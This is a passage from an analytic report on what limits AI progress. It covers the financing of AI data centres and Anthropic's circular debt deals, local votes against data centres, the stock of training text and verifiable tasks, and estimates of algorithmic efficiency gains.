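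These shares compare the bill with American income. They do not measure how much AI investment adds to GDP, because much of the hardware is imported. Epoch AI notes that growth in American spending on computers closely tracks net imports of AI processors.

The economist Basil Halperin calls this limit "running out of GDP". Cunningham and colleagues, including Halperin, summarise the argument that productivity may not grow fast enough to support continued investment in AI research. In September 2026 they listed his paper, *Running out of GDP: Straight lines to long timelines*, as forthcoming, and it does not seem to have appeared by early December.

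AI's share of GDP has to stop rising at some point, and from then on spending on AI can grow only as fast as the economy. With 5 per cent economic growth and hardware that improves 1.5-fold a year, compute would grow about 1.6-fold a year instead of 3.75-fold. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, model the effect on the time horizon, the length of task that an AI system completes half the time. In their model, the time horizon's growth rate is proportional to that of compute, so it would double about a third as often.

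Drawing on other countries' income would not help for long. If spending grows 2.5-fold a year, access to four times as much output delays each threshold by about a year and a half. A lasting solution requires AI to raise economic growth. Some of that effect could come quickly. *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (2026) argues that new capacity could raise measured GDP within months because AI companies currently sell much of their output directly to final users.

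### Raising the money in 2026

The largest technology companies can barely pay for the expansion of data centres from the cash their businesses bring in. Epoch AI found that the combined capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on track to exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter of 2026. The companies are therefore borrowing a rising share of the money, mostly in the bond market, according to BIS's *Financing the AI infrastructure boom* (2026).

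Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026) reports that the Bank of England expects big technology companies to issue more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026, over twice the 2025 amount. That is about 8 per cent of all bonds from companies with good credit ratings. The industry is borrowing more than the British government when chipmakers and data centre operators are included. Dina's *‘Not everybody always wins’* (2026) reports that by the start of October the Bank had counted about $450 billion of AI debt issued in 2026.

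In November the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) called this financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque", and warned that trouble in one part of the financial system had become more likely to spread to others. It also said AI's demand for capital may be pushing up real interest rates worldwide. The Bank did not predict a crash, and found that Britain's financial system had so far held up well.

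Anthropic's borrowing shows how circular financing works. The company announced a $50 billion building programme in November 2025, when its revenue was below $9 billion a year. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traced nearly $50 billion of debt behind the programme. A company set up solely for this deal borrows about $34.5 billion of that from investment funds and banks to buy more than a gigawatt of Google's AI chips. It leases the chips to Anthropic for five years and uses the lease payments to repay its lenders. If Anthropic stops paying, Broadcom, which profits when Google's chips sell, covers losses on $30 billion of the debt. Another $15.2 billion is paying for five data centres with 1.43 gigawatts of capacity. Fluidstack rents the buildings and passes the capacity on to Anthropic, and Google covers part of the loss if Fluidstack stops paying.

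Lenders charged 5.75 per cent on the largest part of the chip debt, which Broadcom guarantees, and 8.5 per cent on the $4.5 billion it does not. Repaying $1 billion in equal instalments over five years costs about $236 million a year at the lower rate and $254 million at the higher one, only 8 per cent more. The difference is small because chips age quickly, so the loans are short and most of each payment repays the amount borrowed. Higher interest rates would slow AI companies a little, but lenders could stop them by refusing to lend at all.

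So far lenders have not refused to finance data centres. Epoch AI concludes that finance is unlikely to be the immediate limit on frontier compute, and notes that lenders committed much of the money before Anthropic's revenue took off. The Information, introducing a panel with executives of three companies that rent out AI chips, called capital the main bottleneck. It cited an estimate by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, that data centres cost up to $50 billion per gigawatt. Anthropic's deals work out at roughly $45 billion per gigawatt. Both accounts can be right, since small cloud companies usually lack a large backer, such as Google or Broadcom, to guarantee their debts.

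The guarantees would cost money only in a downturn. If Anthropic stopped paying, Broadcom would owe money on its guarantee just as its chip sales were falling. Yet Broadcom and its financial partners want to repeat the deal for more than 20 GW of systems by 2028. At the same price per gigawatt, the chips and other hardware would cost about $690 billion, excluding buildings.

Share sales are the other outside source of funds. Anthropic's initial public offering in November 2026 was worth about $81 billion, the largest on record, according to the Associated Press. At $50 billion per gigawatt, that would cover the full cost of 1.6 GW of capacity. Fortune reported that the shares fell below the offer price within a week and then rose to about 45 per cent above it by 4 December, so the price of the next sale is hard to predict.

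### Can revenue keep pace?

Optimists can point to the revenue of the industry's fastest-growing companies. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from about $9 billion at the end of 2025 to more than $47 billion in May 2026, and OpenAI's had passed $25 billion by February, according to Epoch AI. If the laboratories' revenue continues its longer-term trend of tripling each year, it will reach hundreds of billions of dollars before 2030, according to Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*. AI companies may also be able to charge more. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that chatbots are worth far more to their users than the companies earn from them, although competition may keep prices down.

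The big technology companies risk bankruptcy unless their profits grow in line with their spending. Wachter and Wachter calculate how large a productivity boom would justify that spending. According to Windfall Trust's *AI firms are spending as if a boom is coming*, adding two further booms raises average economic growth in their model from 2 to 7 per cent. But the calculation reflects only what the firms believe, and its estimate would be too high if they are all overbuilding out of fear of falling behind.

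The main difficulty is the size of the gap between AI revenue and equipment costs. The latest revenue figures for Anthropic and OpenAI add up to about $72 billion a year. If the annual wear on the five big firms' equipment equals 41 per cent of their 2026 purchases, that wear costs about $310 billion a year, more than four times as much. This comparison overstates the gap because it counts some equipment that has nothing to do with AI and leaves out the cloud companies' own AI revenue. But it also leaves out salaries and electricity, which would widen the gap.

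If revenue triples each year while spending grows 2.5-fold, the ratio of revenue to spending rises by only 20 per cent a year, and a gap of this size would take about eight years to close. By then, annual spending would be larger than the American economy. If spending grows 1.7-fold a year instead, the gap closes in about three years. Revenue can catch up if spending slows, or if the whole industry's revenue grows as fast as Anthropic's did in early 2026.

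More customers do not automatically help laboratories, because each customer uses compute. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reports that laboratories often have to buy capacity before they know the demand. They lose money if they buy too much, while buying too little leads to usage limits and outages for customers, as happened at Anthropic in spring 2026.

Customers also expect modest gains. In the executive survey that Cunningham and colleagues cite, firms expected AI to raise their productivity by 1.4 per cent over three years, which would be worth about $440 billion a year across the whole American economy. On the broad measure, spending would reach about $12 trillion in 2029 if it kept growing 2.5 times a year. Either the executives are badly wrong or spending will stop growing this fast. The executives may well be wrong, since most had not yet seen any effect from AI on which to base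 their forecasts.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says that if the investments fail to earn revenue, companies may cut back sharply, which would slow the fivefold yearly growth of training compute and make progress depend more on better algorithms. The loans already agreed make such a cutback unlikely in 2027, but growth of 2.5 times a year through 2029 requires AI to earn far more than most of its business customers now expect to gain from it.

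### Permission to build

Even a company with money, chips and a power contract needs permission to build, and American voters have become reluctant to give it. On 3 November 2026 they voted on 41 local measures in 10 states to restrict data centre construction, according to a CNBC count cited in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). They sided against data centres in 40 of the 41 votes (Stanciuc, *Data centres lost 40 of 41 US ballot votes*, 2026). The exception was in Harwood, North Dakota.

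Electricity costs were a common complaint. *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message* (Betz, 2026) also mentions land use and local control, while *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Mahoney, 2026) describes anger over pollution. These objections call for different remedies. A developer can protect other customers' bills by paying for its own power plant, but a gas plant near residents makes the pollution worse, and paying for a plant doesn't give residents more say over local land use.

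Towns mostly hold such votes where opposition is already strong, so the results do not measure national opinion. A defeat also does not always mean a cancelled project, since some measures only restrict construction. A more direct count by The Economist in June 2026, relayed by Cunningham and colleagues, found that at least 20 American projects fell through in the first three months of the year because of local opposition, and that cancellations over three years came to $85 billion.

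Opposition has also reached state politics. In Texas, where Democrats made unexpected gains, Governor-elect Gina Hinojosa had called for a moratorium until the legislature could pass restrictions, and Senator-elect James Talarico wants to end the sales tax exemption for data centres, according to *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (Ruddock, 2026). The exemption is projected to cost nearly $3.3 billion. An organiser in El Paso told Ruddock that rural voters had connected this money with the closure of their schools.

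### Do refusals cut capacity or move it?

Nobody seems to have tracked whether the companies behind the cancelled projects built elsewhere. By a rough estimate, the $85 billion of cancelled projects amounts to about 1.9 GW, at $45 billion per gigawatt. If The Economist counted only the buildings, the total could be as much as 8 GW, judging by the debt on Anthropic's five sites. American AI data centres probably had more than 20 GW of capacity at the end of 2025, so even 8 GW of cancellations over three years did not stop the expansion.

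Moving a project takes time. Epoch AI stresses that a site with power is worth far more than an empty field, because the developer has already secured a grid connection, permits and equipment. A company that loses such a site has to start again elsewhere or outbid others for another powered site. Anthropic reduced this risk, perhaps without meaning to, by spreading its programme over five sites and several developers.

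When an industry grows this fast, delaying projects reduces its capacity almost as much as cancelling them. If compute grows 2.6 times a year and chips become 40 per cent more energy-efficient each year, the power capacity of AI data centres grows about 1.9 times a year. Suppose that towns turn away one project in ten and each takes two years to reappear elsewhere. By then total capacity is about 3.4 times larger and the late project is a much smaller share of it, so capacity at any date is about 7 per cent lower than it would have been. That puts the industry about six weeks behind. If the projects never reappeared, the delay would be about nine weeks.

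Local refusals would have to become far more common to change a forecast. If half of all projects had to move, the industry would run eight or nine months late. Moving would also become harder, because companies would be competing for sites in the places that still allowed data centres. A moratorium in a large state such as Texas would matter more than dozens of town votes, since it would remove many sites at once and send their developers to compete for the rest.

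### How AI changes its own supply of money and permission

Better models bring in more revenue, which makes lenders more willing to finance more compute for the next generation. Cunningham and colleagues consider it self-evident that this loop operates inside AI companies, even though AI has yet to change the wider economy much. But a disappointing generation of models would lower expected revenue, make credit harder to get and leave less compute for the next generation.

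The expansion of data centres also creates some of its own opposition, because they can raise electricity bills, which turns voters against them. The Bank of England says AI investment may also be raising interest rates. If so, it is making mortgages and government debt more expensive, including for people who may never use the models.

Losing permission also makes it harder to repay lenders. They are repaid from Fluidstack's rent, which starts only as builders hand over finished capacity. At Lake Mariner, one of Anthropic's five sites, the debt is $3.2 billion at 7.75 per cent, so a year's delay would cost about $250 million in interest. Epoch AI thinks the rate already includes some allowance for construction delays. More town votes like those in November would give lenders reason to ask for a larger allowance, even on projects whose neighbours have not objected.

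Governments can also restrict AI companies because of what their models can do. The Trump administration had mostly left these companies alone until Anthropic built Mythos, a model with unusually strong hacking abilities. Cunningham and colleagues see the government's reaction as a reason to give political barriers more weight. They add that even minor obstacles to releasing a model would slow revenue and leave less money for more compute.

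## Data and ways of checking answers

A company that has the money, chips and power for a larger training run also needs data to train the model on. For years that data was mostly text that people had put on the internet. The supply of such text grows slowly, so researchers worried that developers would run out of it. Developers have since found other data, but now they often lack a reliable way to tell whether a model's answer is right.

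### The stock of human text

Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2022), in *Will we run out of data?*, compared the amount of public human text with the amount used in the largest training runs. Their 2024 revision took Google's index, about 250 billion pages, as the size of the searchable web. At an average of about 7,000 bytes of plain text per page and about four bytes per token, that gives roughly 500 trillion tokens, with a 95 per cent interval from 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion.

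Much of this text is too low in quality to help a model. Filtering experiments suggest that developers could use 10 to 40 per cent of it without losing much performance. But developers can also train a model on the same text several times, which Villalobos and colleagues treated as equivalent to having up to five times as much text. The two adjustments nearly cancel out, leaving an effective stock of about 400 trillion tokens. Villalobos and colleagues expected the web to grow by at most 10 per cent a year.

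The largest datasets held about 10 trillion tokens in 2024 and had been growing by a factor of 2.4 each year. At that rate, they would reach 400 trillion in a little over four years. The study's median date for using up the stock was 2028, with a range of 2026 to 2032. Many developers train a smaller model on extra text because a small model is cheaper to run. Heavy use of this practice would bring the date forward by about a year.

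The usual rule of 20 tokens per parameter links these figures to compute. Training takes about 6 FLOP per parameter per token, so a run of C FLOP needs

$$D = \sqrt{\tfrac{20}{6}\,C}$$

tokens. A run of 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP would use the whole 400 trillion. The run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP that Epoch AI judged feasible by 2030 would need about 820 trillion, twice the stock.

Paying people to write more would not solve the shortage of training text. Ten million people typing full time would produce about 70 trillion words a year and cost hundreds of billions of dollars. Private messages and closed social networks hold a lot of text, but using all of it would delay the shortage by only about a year and a half and would seriously violate users' privacy.

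Villalobos and colleagues saw more promise in synthetic data, which models generate. OpenAI's models were reportedly producing 100 billion words a day by 2024, or 36.5 trillion a year. But models trained repeatedly on their own output can lose the variety of human writing. Synthetic data had worked best in mathematics, programming and games, where a program can discard wrong answers. The researchers concluded that developers would probably get past the shortage of text.

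### From text to scored tasks

Forethought, a research organisation that studies how advanced AI might develop, thinks the shortage of good internet text held back progress in 2025, but that new techniques such as reinforcement learning kept up the overall pace.

In this kind of reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, a program scores each attempt, and training makes the choices in the high-scoring attempts more likely. The model generates its own training data, so the size of the internet matters less, but somebody still has to supply the tasks and the scoring. A training environment combines these with software the model can act in. In one environment, the model might have to order an item from a copy of a shopping website, and a program would check whether it ordered the right one.

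*Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (Millidge, 2025) describes near-exact copies of sites such as Airbnb and Amazon, and estimates that the data companies Scale AI and Surge AI each have yearly revenue of around $1 billion. According to Forethought, Mercor, a marketplace for credentialed experts, had reportedly reached annualized revenue of about $2 billion by mid-2026. OpenAI reportedly paid more than 100 former investment bankers about $150 an hour to build financial models as examples. The data companies' revenues overstate how much expert work goes into frontier models, because they also cover profit margins, routine labelling and work for other customers.

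Reinforcement learning also needs the model to succeed occasionally. If a model solves a problem in 1 per cent of attempts, a batch of 64 attempts has a 47 per cent chance of containing at least one success. If it succeeds once in 10,000 attempts, the chance falls to 0.6 per cent. When all the attempts fail, they get the same score and the training program has nothing to reinforce. The model must first learn enough from text to succeed sometimes, so a shortage of text can still limit reinforcement learning indirectly.

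The bigger constraint is that many tasks cannot be scored reliably. In *Grounded Scaling*, Ding and Wang (2026) even argue that the world is running out of verifiable signal rather than tokens, but they work for Alibaba, whose online marketplaces resemble the environments they recommend.

### Checking a proof and checking an architecture

Checking a mathematical proof can take very little work. Lean, a programming language that appeared in 2013, lets a mathematician or an AI system write a theorem and its proof as code. A small program called the kernel tests whether each step follows from the rules. Subramanian (2026) notes in *Lean* that the proof can come from an untrusted source, because only the kernel needs to be trustworthy. A person should still read the theorem's statement, since a correct proof of the wrong statement is useless.

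Without such a program, the same work is hard to check. The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) points out that no mathematician can personally verify every result. OpenAI tried an internal model on ten research-level problems in February 2026 and reported in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that correctness was hard to establish without expert review. Whether a task can be checked therefore depends partly on the tools people have built for it.

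Some AI research tasks are easier to check than others. An engineer can check a change meant to make an existing model faster by running the model and timing it. A new architecture, or network design, is much harder to judge because somebody has to train a model that uses it. Cunningham and colleagues therefore expect AI to help less with architectures than with making models run efficiently.

A small training run of 10¹⁹ FLOP takes one H100 about seven hours, if the chip averages 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second. A run as large as the biggest of 2024, at 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, would take about 35 million H100-hours. Laboratories therefore rely on small tests, but these can lead them to reject a good design whose benefits appear only at large scale, or to approve a bad one.

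Choosing which line of research to pursue is even harder to score, because nobody learns how the rejected options would have turned out. Yet AI seems to be improving at such choices. Cunningham and colleagues cite an Anthropic comparison in which Claude Mythos Preview beat human researchers on research decisions 64 per cent of the time in April 2026, up from 50 per cent for the 2025 models. This is one test by the model's developer, but it is evidence against the idea that AI can learn only what a program can score.

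### The mathematics results of 2026

The effect of easy checking is clearest in mathematics. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, published in August 2026, resolved or made substantial progress on ten long-standing problems in areas from sphere packing to quantum complexity. The tokens needed to find all ten solutions would have cost about $2,000. The model then wrote a Lean proof for each.

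On 6 October OpenAI released a far larger batch in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. It contained 722 manuscripts in 372 families of related results, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. The model had attempted roughly 4,000 problems, and most results took the equivalent of about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro.

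If each family corresponds to one problem, the model made progress on about one problem in eleven. That rate is excellent when a program can check the results, because failures use up only compute, but it would be poor for medical treatments, which have to be tried on patients to find the one that works.

Sources differ on how many of the manuscripts came with Lean proofs. Actu Alt Plus' *OpenAI et les maths* (2026) counted 162 of the 722, or 22 per cent, two days after the release. In November the Xena Project, which promotes computer-checked mathematics, put the share at about 45 per cent. OpenAI may have added proofs in the meantime.

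Easy checking also makes it possible to test AI systems on problems with no known solution. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) introduces a benchmark of 68 problems that nobody had solved when Epoch AI chose them. Each has a formal statement in Lean, so a program can check a solution even if no human has seen one before.

These results do not prove that checkability caused the progress. In the August work, the model wrote the Lean proofs after it had found the arguments, so Lean made the results trustworthy but does not explain how the model found them. Scored problems probably mattered more during training, but OpenAI publishes little about that.

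The pattern extends beyond mathematics. Genewein and colleagues' list of recent AI achievements includes moving a 500,000-line program to another programming language in under two weeks and drafting patches for nearly a thousand security flaws in Linux. Software tests can check the converted program, and a working attack can confirm a security flaw. The list also includes proposing new uses for existing drugs, but these proposals take laboratory work to confirm. Any list of achievements will favour fields where results can be checked, because successes are hard to recognise when nobody can verify them.

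### Narrow and broad capabilities

If AI improves fastest where answers are easy to check, it could become much better at AI research without becoming much better at most other work. Cunningham and colleagues model this by dividing AI capability into narrow capability, which helps improve algorithms, and broad capability, which produces economic output. In their model, only narrow capability feeds back into AI research, so that research can accelerate whether or not broad capability keeps up.

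Suppose narrow capability has an elasticity of 0.5 with respect to algorithmic efficiency, while broad capability has an elasticity of only 0.05 because AI companies lack data on most jobs. A hundredfold gain in algorithmic efficiency would then multiply narrow capability by 10 and broad capability by 1.26. AI research would be transformed, while most of the economy would change little.

Cunningham and colleagues consider a narrow acceleration more likely in the near term than a broad one, though they admit that this split is too clean. Work that is easy to check includes much of programming and mathematics as well as AI research, and perhaps parts of computational chemistry, so a narrow acceleration would still have real but very uneven economic effects.

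A system with narrow abilities might also find a way to broaden them. While trying to raise a benchmark score, it could discover an algorithm that learns a new job from a few examples and keeps learning as it works. The gap between narrow and broad capability would then close quickly.

### Can AI research remove the need for data?

Forethought builds on that possibility in a 2026 article and argues that data shortages will slow very rapid AI progress but not stop it. It divides the future into three phases. In the first, scaling continues until AI matches people at AI research. In the second, AI rapidly improves its own software inside data centres. In the third, it learns the jobs of the wider economy. Forethought accepts that a shortage of data could significantly delay the first phase, since few records show good research judgement, but it is optimistic about the other two.

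One worry is that past progress relied on exponentially growing datasets. Forethought replies that software progress means getting the same ability from less compute and data, and that researchers can reuse one dataset for many experiments. This is a good answer to the worry about data, but it does not remove the need for compute.

Data quality is another worry. Developers now improve their data by paying experts and by building tasks from software that people have already written. Once AI surpasses the best human work, it will have to produce better examples itself, which takes a lot of thinking and therefore compute. Forethought expects this to be possible because setting a hard problem and checking the answer is often easier than solving it.

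New inventions also start with little training data about them. Today's models can work with the Transformer, the network design behind most language models, partly because people have written millions of posts, tutorials and programs about it. If AI invents a replacement, AI will have to write that material itself, extra work that Forethought calls a "paradigm tax".

Forethought argues that these last two problems make every step harder by about the same proportion, so progress still accelerates. In its example, two successive steps would have taken four months and one month. If both take 50 per cent longer, they last six months and six weeks.

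This argument is safer the stronger the acceleration would have been without the handicap. In Forethought's example, the handicap would have to quadruple between the two steps to cancel the acceleration. But if the steps would have taken 4 months and 3.5 months without it, a 14 per cent increase would be enough. The handicap might well grow, since AI would be moving further from anything people know how to score.

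The last worry is that AI would need millions of examples of every job. Forethought expects AI to have invented a much more data-efficient way of learning by then. If 1,000 people in a job recorded their work for four months, AI would have over 300 years of experience to learn from.

Today's models train on 100,000 to a million times as many tokens as a person processes in a lifetime. The table shows how many people would have to record their work for four months to train a model to do a job that takes a person ten years to master.

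| Data needed, relative to a person | Experience needed | People recording for four months |
|---|---|---|
| same | 10 years | 30 |
| 100 times | 1,000 years | 3,000 |
| 1,000 times | 10,000 years | 30,000 |
| 100,000 times | 1 million years | 3 million |

Few occupations in any one country employ three million people. But the bottom row is probably too pessimistic, because a model that already knows language and arithmetic does not have to learn a job from scratch. A model that needed 1,000 times as much data as a person could still learn common jobs, such as accounting, but would struggle with specialities that only a few hundred people practise.

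There are good reasons to think AI could find a more data-efficient learning algorithm. The human brain shows that one is possible. Learning methods also transfer better than trained models do. A network trained on chess cannot play Go, but the method behind the game-playing system AlphaZero produced networks that mastered each game. Testing data efficiency also takes fairly few resources, because a researcher can give an algorithm a small dataset from an unfamiliar task and measure how much it learns.

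The main doubt is whether AI can find the new algorithm without already having it. A reader of the article objected that rapid self-improvement may require human-like data efficiency from the start, because researchers working on new problems have only a handful of examples to learn from. If so, people would have to discover the algorithm first. Forethought expects AI to compensate with its speed and numbers. It also admits that nobody knows how much the data efficiency of language model training has improved so far.

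Companies may also refuse to share their records. Forethought describes a hypothetical industry of three firms that each earn $1 a year. If all three sell their data to an AI company, the industry earns $9, or $3 per firm if split equally. But if only two sell, the third can earn $4 by keeping its data, so each firm has a reason to wait for the others to sell first. Forethought still guesses that AI could automate most work in competitive industries within a year of the rapid software phase, because firms that refused to share would fall behind.

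### How much algorithmic progress comes from better data?

Forecasts of rapid software progress usually extrapolate past gains in algorithmic efficiency. Millidge argues that most of these gains came from better data. Qwen3, a Chinese model from 2025, has nearly the same architecture as Meta's Llama 2 from 2023 but performs far better, which Millidge attributes almost entirely to its training data. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* also calls "algorithmic progress" a bit of a misnomer, because the term includes better data.

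Millidge based this judgement on experience and proposed an experiment to test it. *Pretraining progress is mostly data* reports a similar experiment. The researchers trained small models, using up to 10¹⁹ FLOP, on combinations of model designs and public datasets from 2019 to 2025. Better data cut the compute needed for a given score by a factor of 12.0, and better designs cut it by a factor of 3.7.

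The two gains overlap, so together they cut the compute by a factor of about 15, not the 44 that multiplying them would give. This equals a 1.57-fold gain a year, well below the usual estimate of threefold, partly because many design improvements only help in larger models. The tests were also mostly multiple-choice questions. The experiment supports Millidge's view for small models but may exaggerate the role of data in frontier models.

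Better data came mainly from filtering the same web pages more cleverly, and gains from filtering cannot continue forever. On a logarithmic scale, data accounts for about two-thirds of the two separate gains combined. If that share of the threefold yearly growth in algorithmic efficiency stopped, efficiency would grow about 1.44-fold a year. Effective compute would then grow 5.4-fold a year instead of 11.25-fold, and a thousandfold increase would take 4.1 years instead of 2.9.

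Forethought accepts that its forecasts would be too aggressive if data becomes much harder to improve. Millidge thinks the need for so many expert-made examples suggests that current models lack the core ability to learn that AGI requires, which is a reason to expect AGI later. But data work may be unusually easy to automate. The AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt, cited in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, notes that AI could simply train models on different datasets and compare the scores. Cunningham and colleagues likewise think that AI could help build more and more training environments, whereas filtering web text gives a one-time gain.

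### Data as a by-product of work

The wider economy also produces data as it operates. *Data-Driven Automation* (Farboodi, Koh and Xia, 2026) models an economy in which every task generates data about how to do it. Firms give each task to people or machines, whichever is cheaper. As data accumulates, machines become more productive and take over more tasks.

In a model where tasks are complements, machines eventually do nearly everything. The economy cannot do without the tasks that machines can't yet do, so people keep doing them, and that work generates the data machines need to learn them.

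However, it can take a very long time. With a fixed stock of capital, the share of tasks that people do falls as a power law. For example, if the share were inversely proportional to the number of years and stood at 10 per cent after ten years, it would reach 1 per cent only after 100 years. Machines could do the remaining tasks, but people would do them more cheaply. The speed also depends on how well data from one task helps with another. A core of closely related tasks can be automated quickly while a lack of useful data delays automation in the rest of the economy, much as in a narrow acceleration.

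Farboodi and colleagues treat data rather than research as the source of better machines, so their model leaves out the discovery on which Forethought relies. If records accumulate steadily, an algorithm that needs a hundredth of the data has the same effect as collecting records for a hundred times as long. In the example, such an algorithm would cut the share of tasks that people do from 10 per cent to 0.1 per cent almost at once. Without it, AI could automate most AI research years before it can do essentially all cognitive work, so forecasters should date the two events separately.

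## Better algorithms and missing abilities

The far less data-hungry learning method that Forethought hopes for would be an unusually large algorithmic advance. Smaller advances happen all the time, but nobody can observe their total effect directly. Researchers measure how much AI ability has grown, subtract the growth that extra compute explains, and count the remainder as algorithmic progress. Economists measure technological progress in much the same way, as the growth in output that extra labour and capital do not explain. In both cases the remainder also includes whatever researchers measured badly or left out, and in AI it includes the effect of better data.

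### How fast algorithms improve

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, analysed about 230 models from 2012 to 2023. They started from an equation for a model's loss, its average error when it predicts the next piece of text:

$$L = E + \frac{a}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{b}{D^{\beta}}$$

N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, E is the error that no model can avoid, and the other letters are constants. Ho and colleagues multiplied N and D by factors that grow every year, so that a model from 2023 could match a much larger one from 2012. Their best fit implied that the compute needed to reach a given loss halved about every eight months. That is a 2.8-fold gain in efficiency each year, which most writers round to 3.

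In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill and colleagues got a similar answer from the time horizon, which doubled every seven months from 2019 to 2025 (about 3.3-fold growth a year). They compared models of different sizes from the same family, which share the same algorithms, and found that 1 per cent more compute lengthened the time horizon by about 0.45 per cent. For compute alone to explain the trend, it would have had to grow by a factor of $3.3^{1/0.45}$, or about 14, each year. Compute grew about fourfold a year, which leaves a factor of about 3.5 for algorithms.

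In February 2026, Anson Ho, a lead author of the 2024 estimate, gave a higher figure in an article for Epoch AI. He guessed that algorithmic progress is about 10-fold a year if it includes post-training, the further training that turns a text predictor into a useful assistant. At that rate, with hardware and spending growing as before, effective compute would increase a thousandfold in 1.9 years instead of 2.9.

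None of these numbers is precise. The 95 per cent interval for the 2024 estimate, recalculated with newer data, runs from 1.5 to 64, and the one for Whitfill and colleagues' estimate runs from 1.9 to 37. Ho gives his own guess an 80 per cent range of 2 to 50. The data are thin because companies rarely publish how much compute they use, and comparing just two models can give an implausible rate. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 with similar scores and roughly a fifth of the training compute, which over a full year would be a gain of 5¹², or about 244 million. The statistical method also assumes that every laboratory has equally good algorithms at any given date. Parker Whitfill has argued that, after correcting for this, the true rate could be up to nine times slower than estimated.

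The disagreement is partly about what to count. Ho and colleagues left out post-training, and Ho estimates that the first reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, improved on some science and mathematics tests by as much as roughly ten times the training compute would have achieved. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates that the compute needed to match an existing ability falls by a factor of 16 to 60 a year. Catching up is easier than leading because a small model can learn from a larger model's answers, a method called distillation. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97 per cent of the larger model's abilities with 3 per cent of the training compute. But someone has to train the larger model first, so a high rate of catching up is weak evidence of how fast the most capable models are improving.

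Even in one well-documented case, the estimated rate of progress depends on what is counted. OpenAI spent about $43,000 to train GPT-2 in 2019, and a program called nanochat now trains a model of similar ability for $73, about 600 times less. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), the researcher Steven Byrnes guesses that cheaper hardware accounts for a factor of 6, better learning algorithms for 5, code tuned to the hardware for 2.5 and better data for 8. Over seven years, these figures imply that the cost fell 2.5-fold a year, or 1.9-fold without the cheaper hardware. Learning algorithms alone contributed only 1.3-fold a year. The 700-fold saving that Cunningham and colleagues report is in compute rather than money, for a model that matches GPT-2's loss.

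Byrnes also suspects that some insiders count the same gain twice. Suppose a company buys more chips, and the share of their speed it can use falls from 60 to 40 per cent because the connections between the chips cannot keep up. If its engineers bring the share back to 60 per cent, they may record a 1.5-fold algorithmic gain that the company has already counted as more compute. Such gains also cannot compound for long, since the share can never pass 100 per cent.

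### Gains that grow with scale

Hans Gundlach and colleagues at MIT tried to find out which inventions produced the measured gains. For *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, they changed one component of a small Transformer at a time and measured how much compute it then needed to reach a fixed loss. Most components made less than a twofold difference. All the improvements together reduced the compute needed by a factor of 7.9, including the gain from replacing the LSTM, the leading design for language models before the Transformer. Multiplying the separate gains gives 21.7, so the improvements partly overlap. Ho and colleagues' estimate implies a 22,000-fold total gain between 2012 and 2023.

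To explain the gap, Gundlach and colleagues trained LSTMs and Transformers at a range of sizes. The Transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as the LSTM at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP. They then extrapolated the trend to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, a typical budget for a notable model in 2023, where the switch to early Transformers multiplied efficiency by 352. The rule of 20 tokens per parameter, which replaced an older rule that gave large models too little text, multiplied it by another 3.7, and all other changes together by 2.6. The total gain is roughly 3,400-fold, and nearly all of it comes from the first two changes, whose benefits grew as developers scaled up.

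This makes any growth rate depend on the baseline. Suppose a laboratory adopts a modern Transformer and never improves it, but trains it with more compute every year. Its efficiency relative to an LSTM seems to rise by about 63 per cent a year, because the gap between the two designs keeps widening. Relative to a basic Transformer, it is always twice as efficient, so algorithmic progress is zero.

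Cunningham and colleagues consider the dependence on scale conclusively shown, but Ho is more cautious. The LSTM experiments stopped below 10¹⁷ FLOP, so the result for 2023 extrapolates across five orders of magnitude, and few people have tried to tune a large LSTM well. The two big changes still account for most of the gain if the difference between the slopes is 25 per cent larger or smaller, which suggests the direction of the effect is right even if the factor of 352 is not. But the experiments did not test better data or post-training. Ho notes that models improved in the year to early 2026 without much growth in training compute, and thinks better data explains this more easily than scale does.

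### If compute stops growing

The usual way of measuring algorithmic progress assumes that ability C equals A × T, where A is algorithmic efficiency and T is training compute. Cunningham and colleagues compare this with an extreme alternative:

$$C = \min(A, T) \cdot T$$

Here the first factor depends only on the smaller of A and T, so better algorithms raise ability only if there is enough compute to use them. In the table, both start at 10, then A rises tenfold, and then compute rises to match.

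| A | T | Ability if C = A·T | Ability if C = min(A,T)·T |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 100 | 100 |
| 100 | 10 | 1,000 | 100 |
| 100 | 30 | 3,000 | 900 |
| 100 | 100 | 10,000 | 10,000 |

A tenfold better algorithm raises ability tenfold under the first formula, but under the second it has no effect until more compute is available. Tenfold more compute then raises ability a hundredfold, because the algorithm's tenfold gain also takes effect.

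Both formulas give the same first and last rows. If algorithms and compute had always grown in step, the historical record would look identical under either formula, and forecasters could not use it to predict what happens when only one of them grows. The second formula can also make algorithms appear to improve when they haven't. When A is larger than T, ability equals T². An analyst who divides ability by compute, as the standard method does, gets T and reports that algorithms are improving exactly as fast as compute is growing, even if nobody has invented anything for years. This apparent progress would stop if spending on compute stopped.

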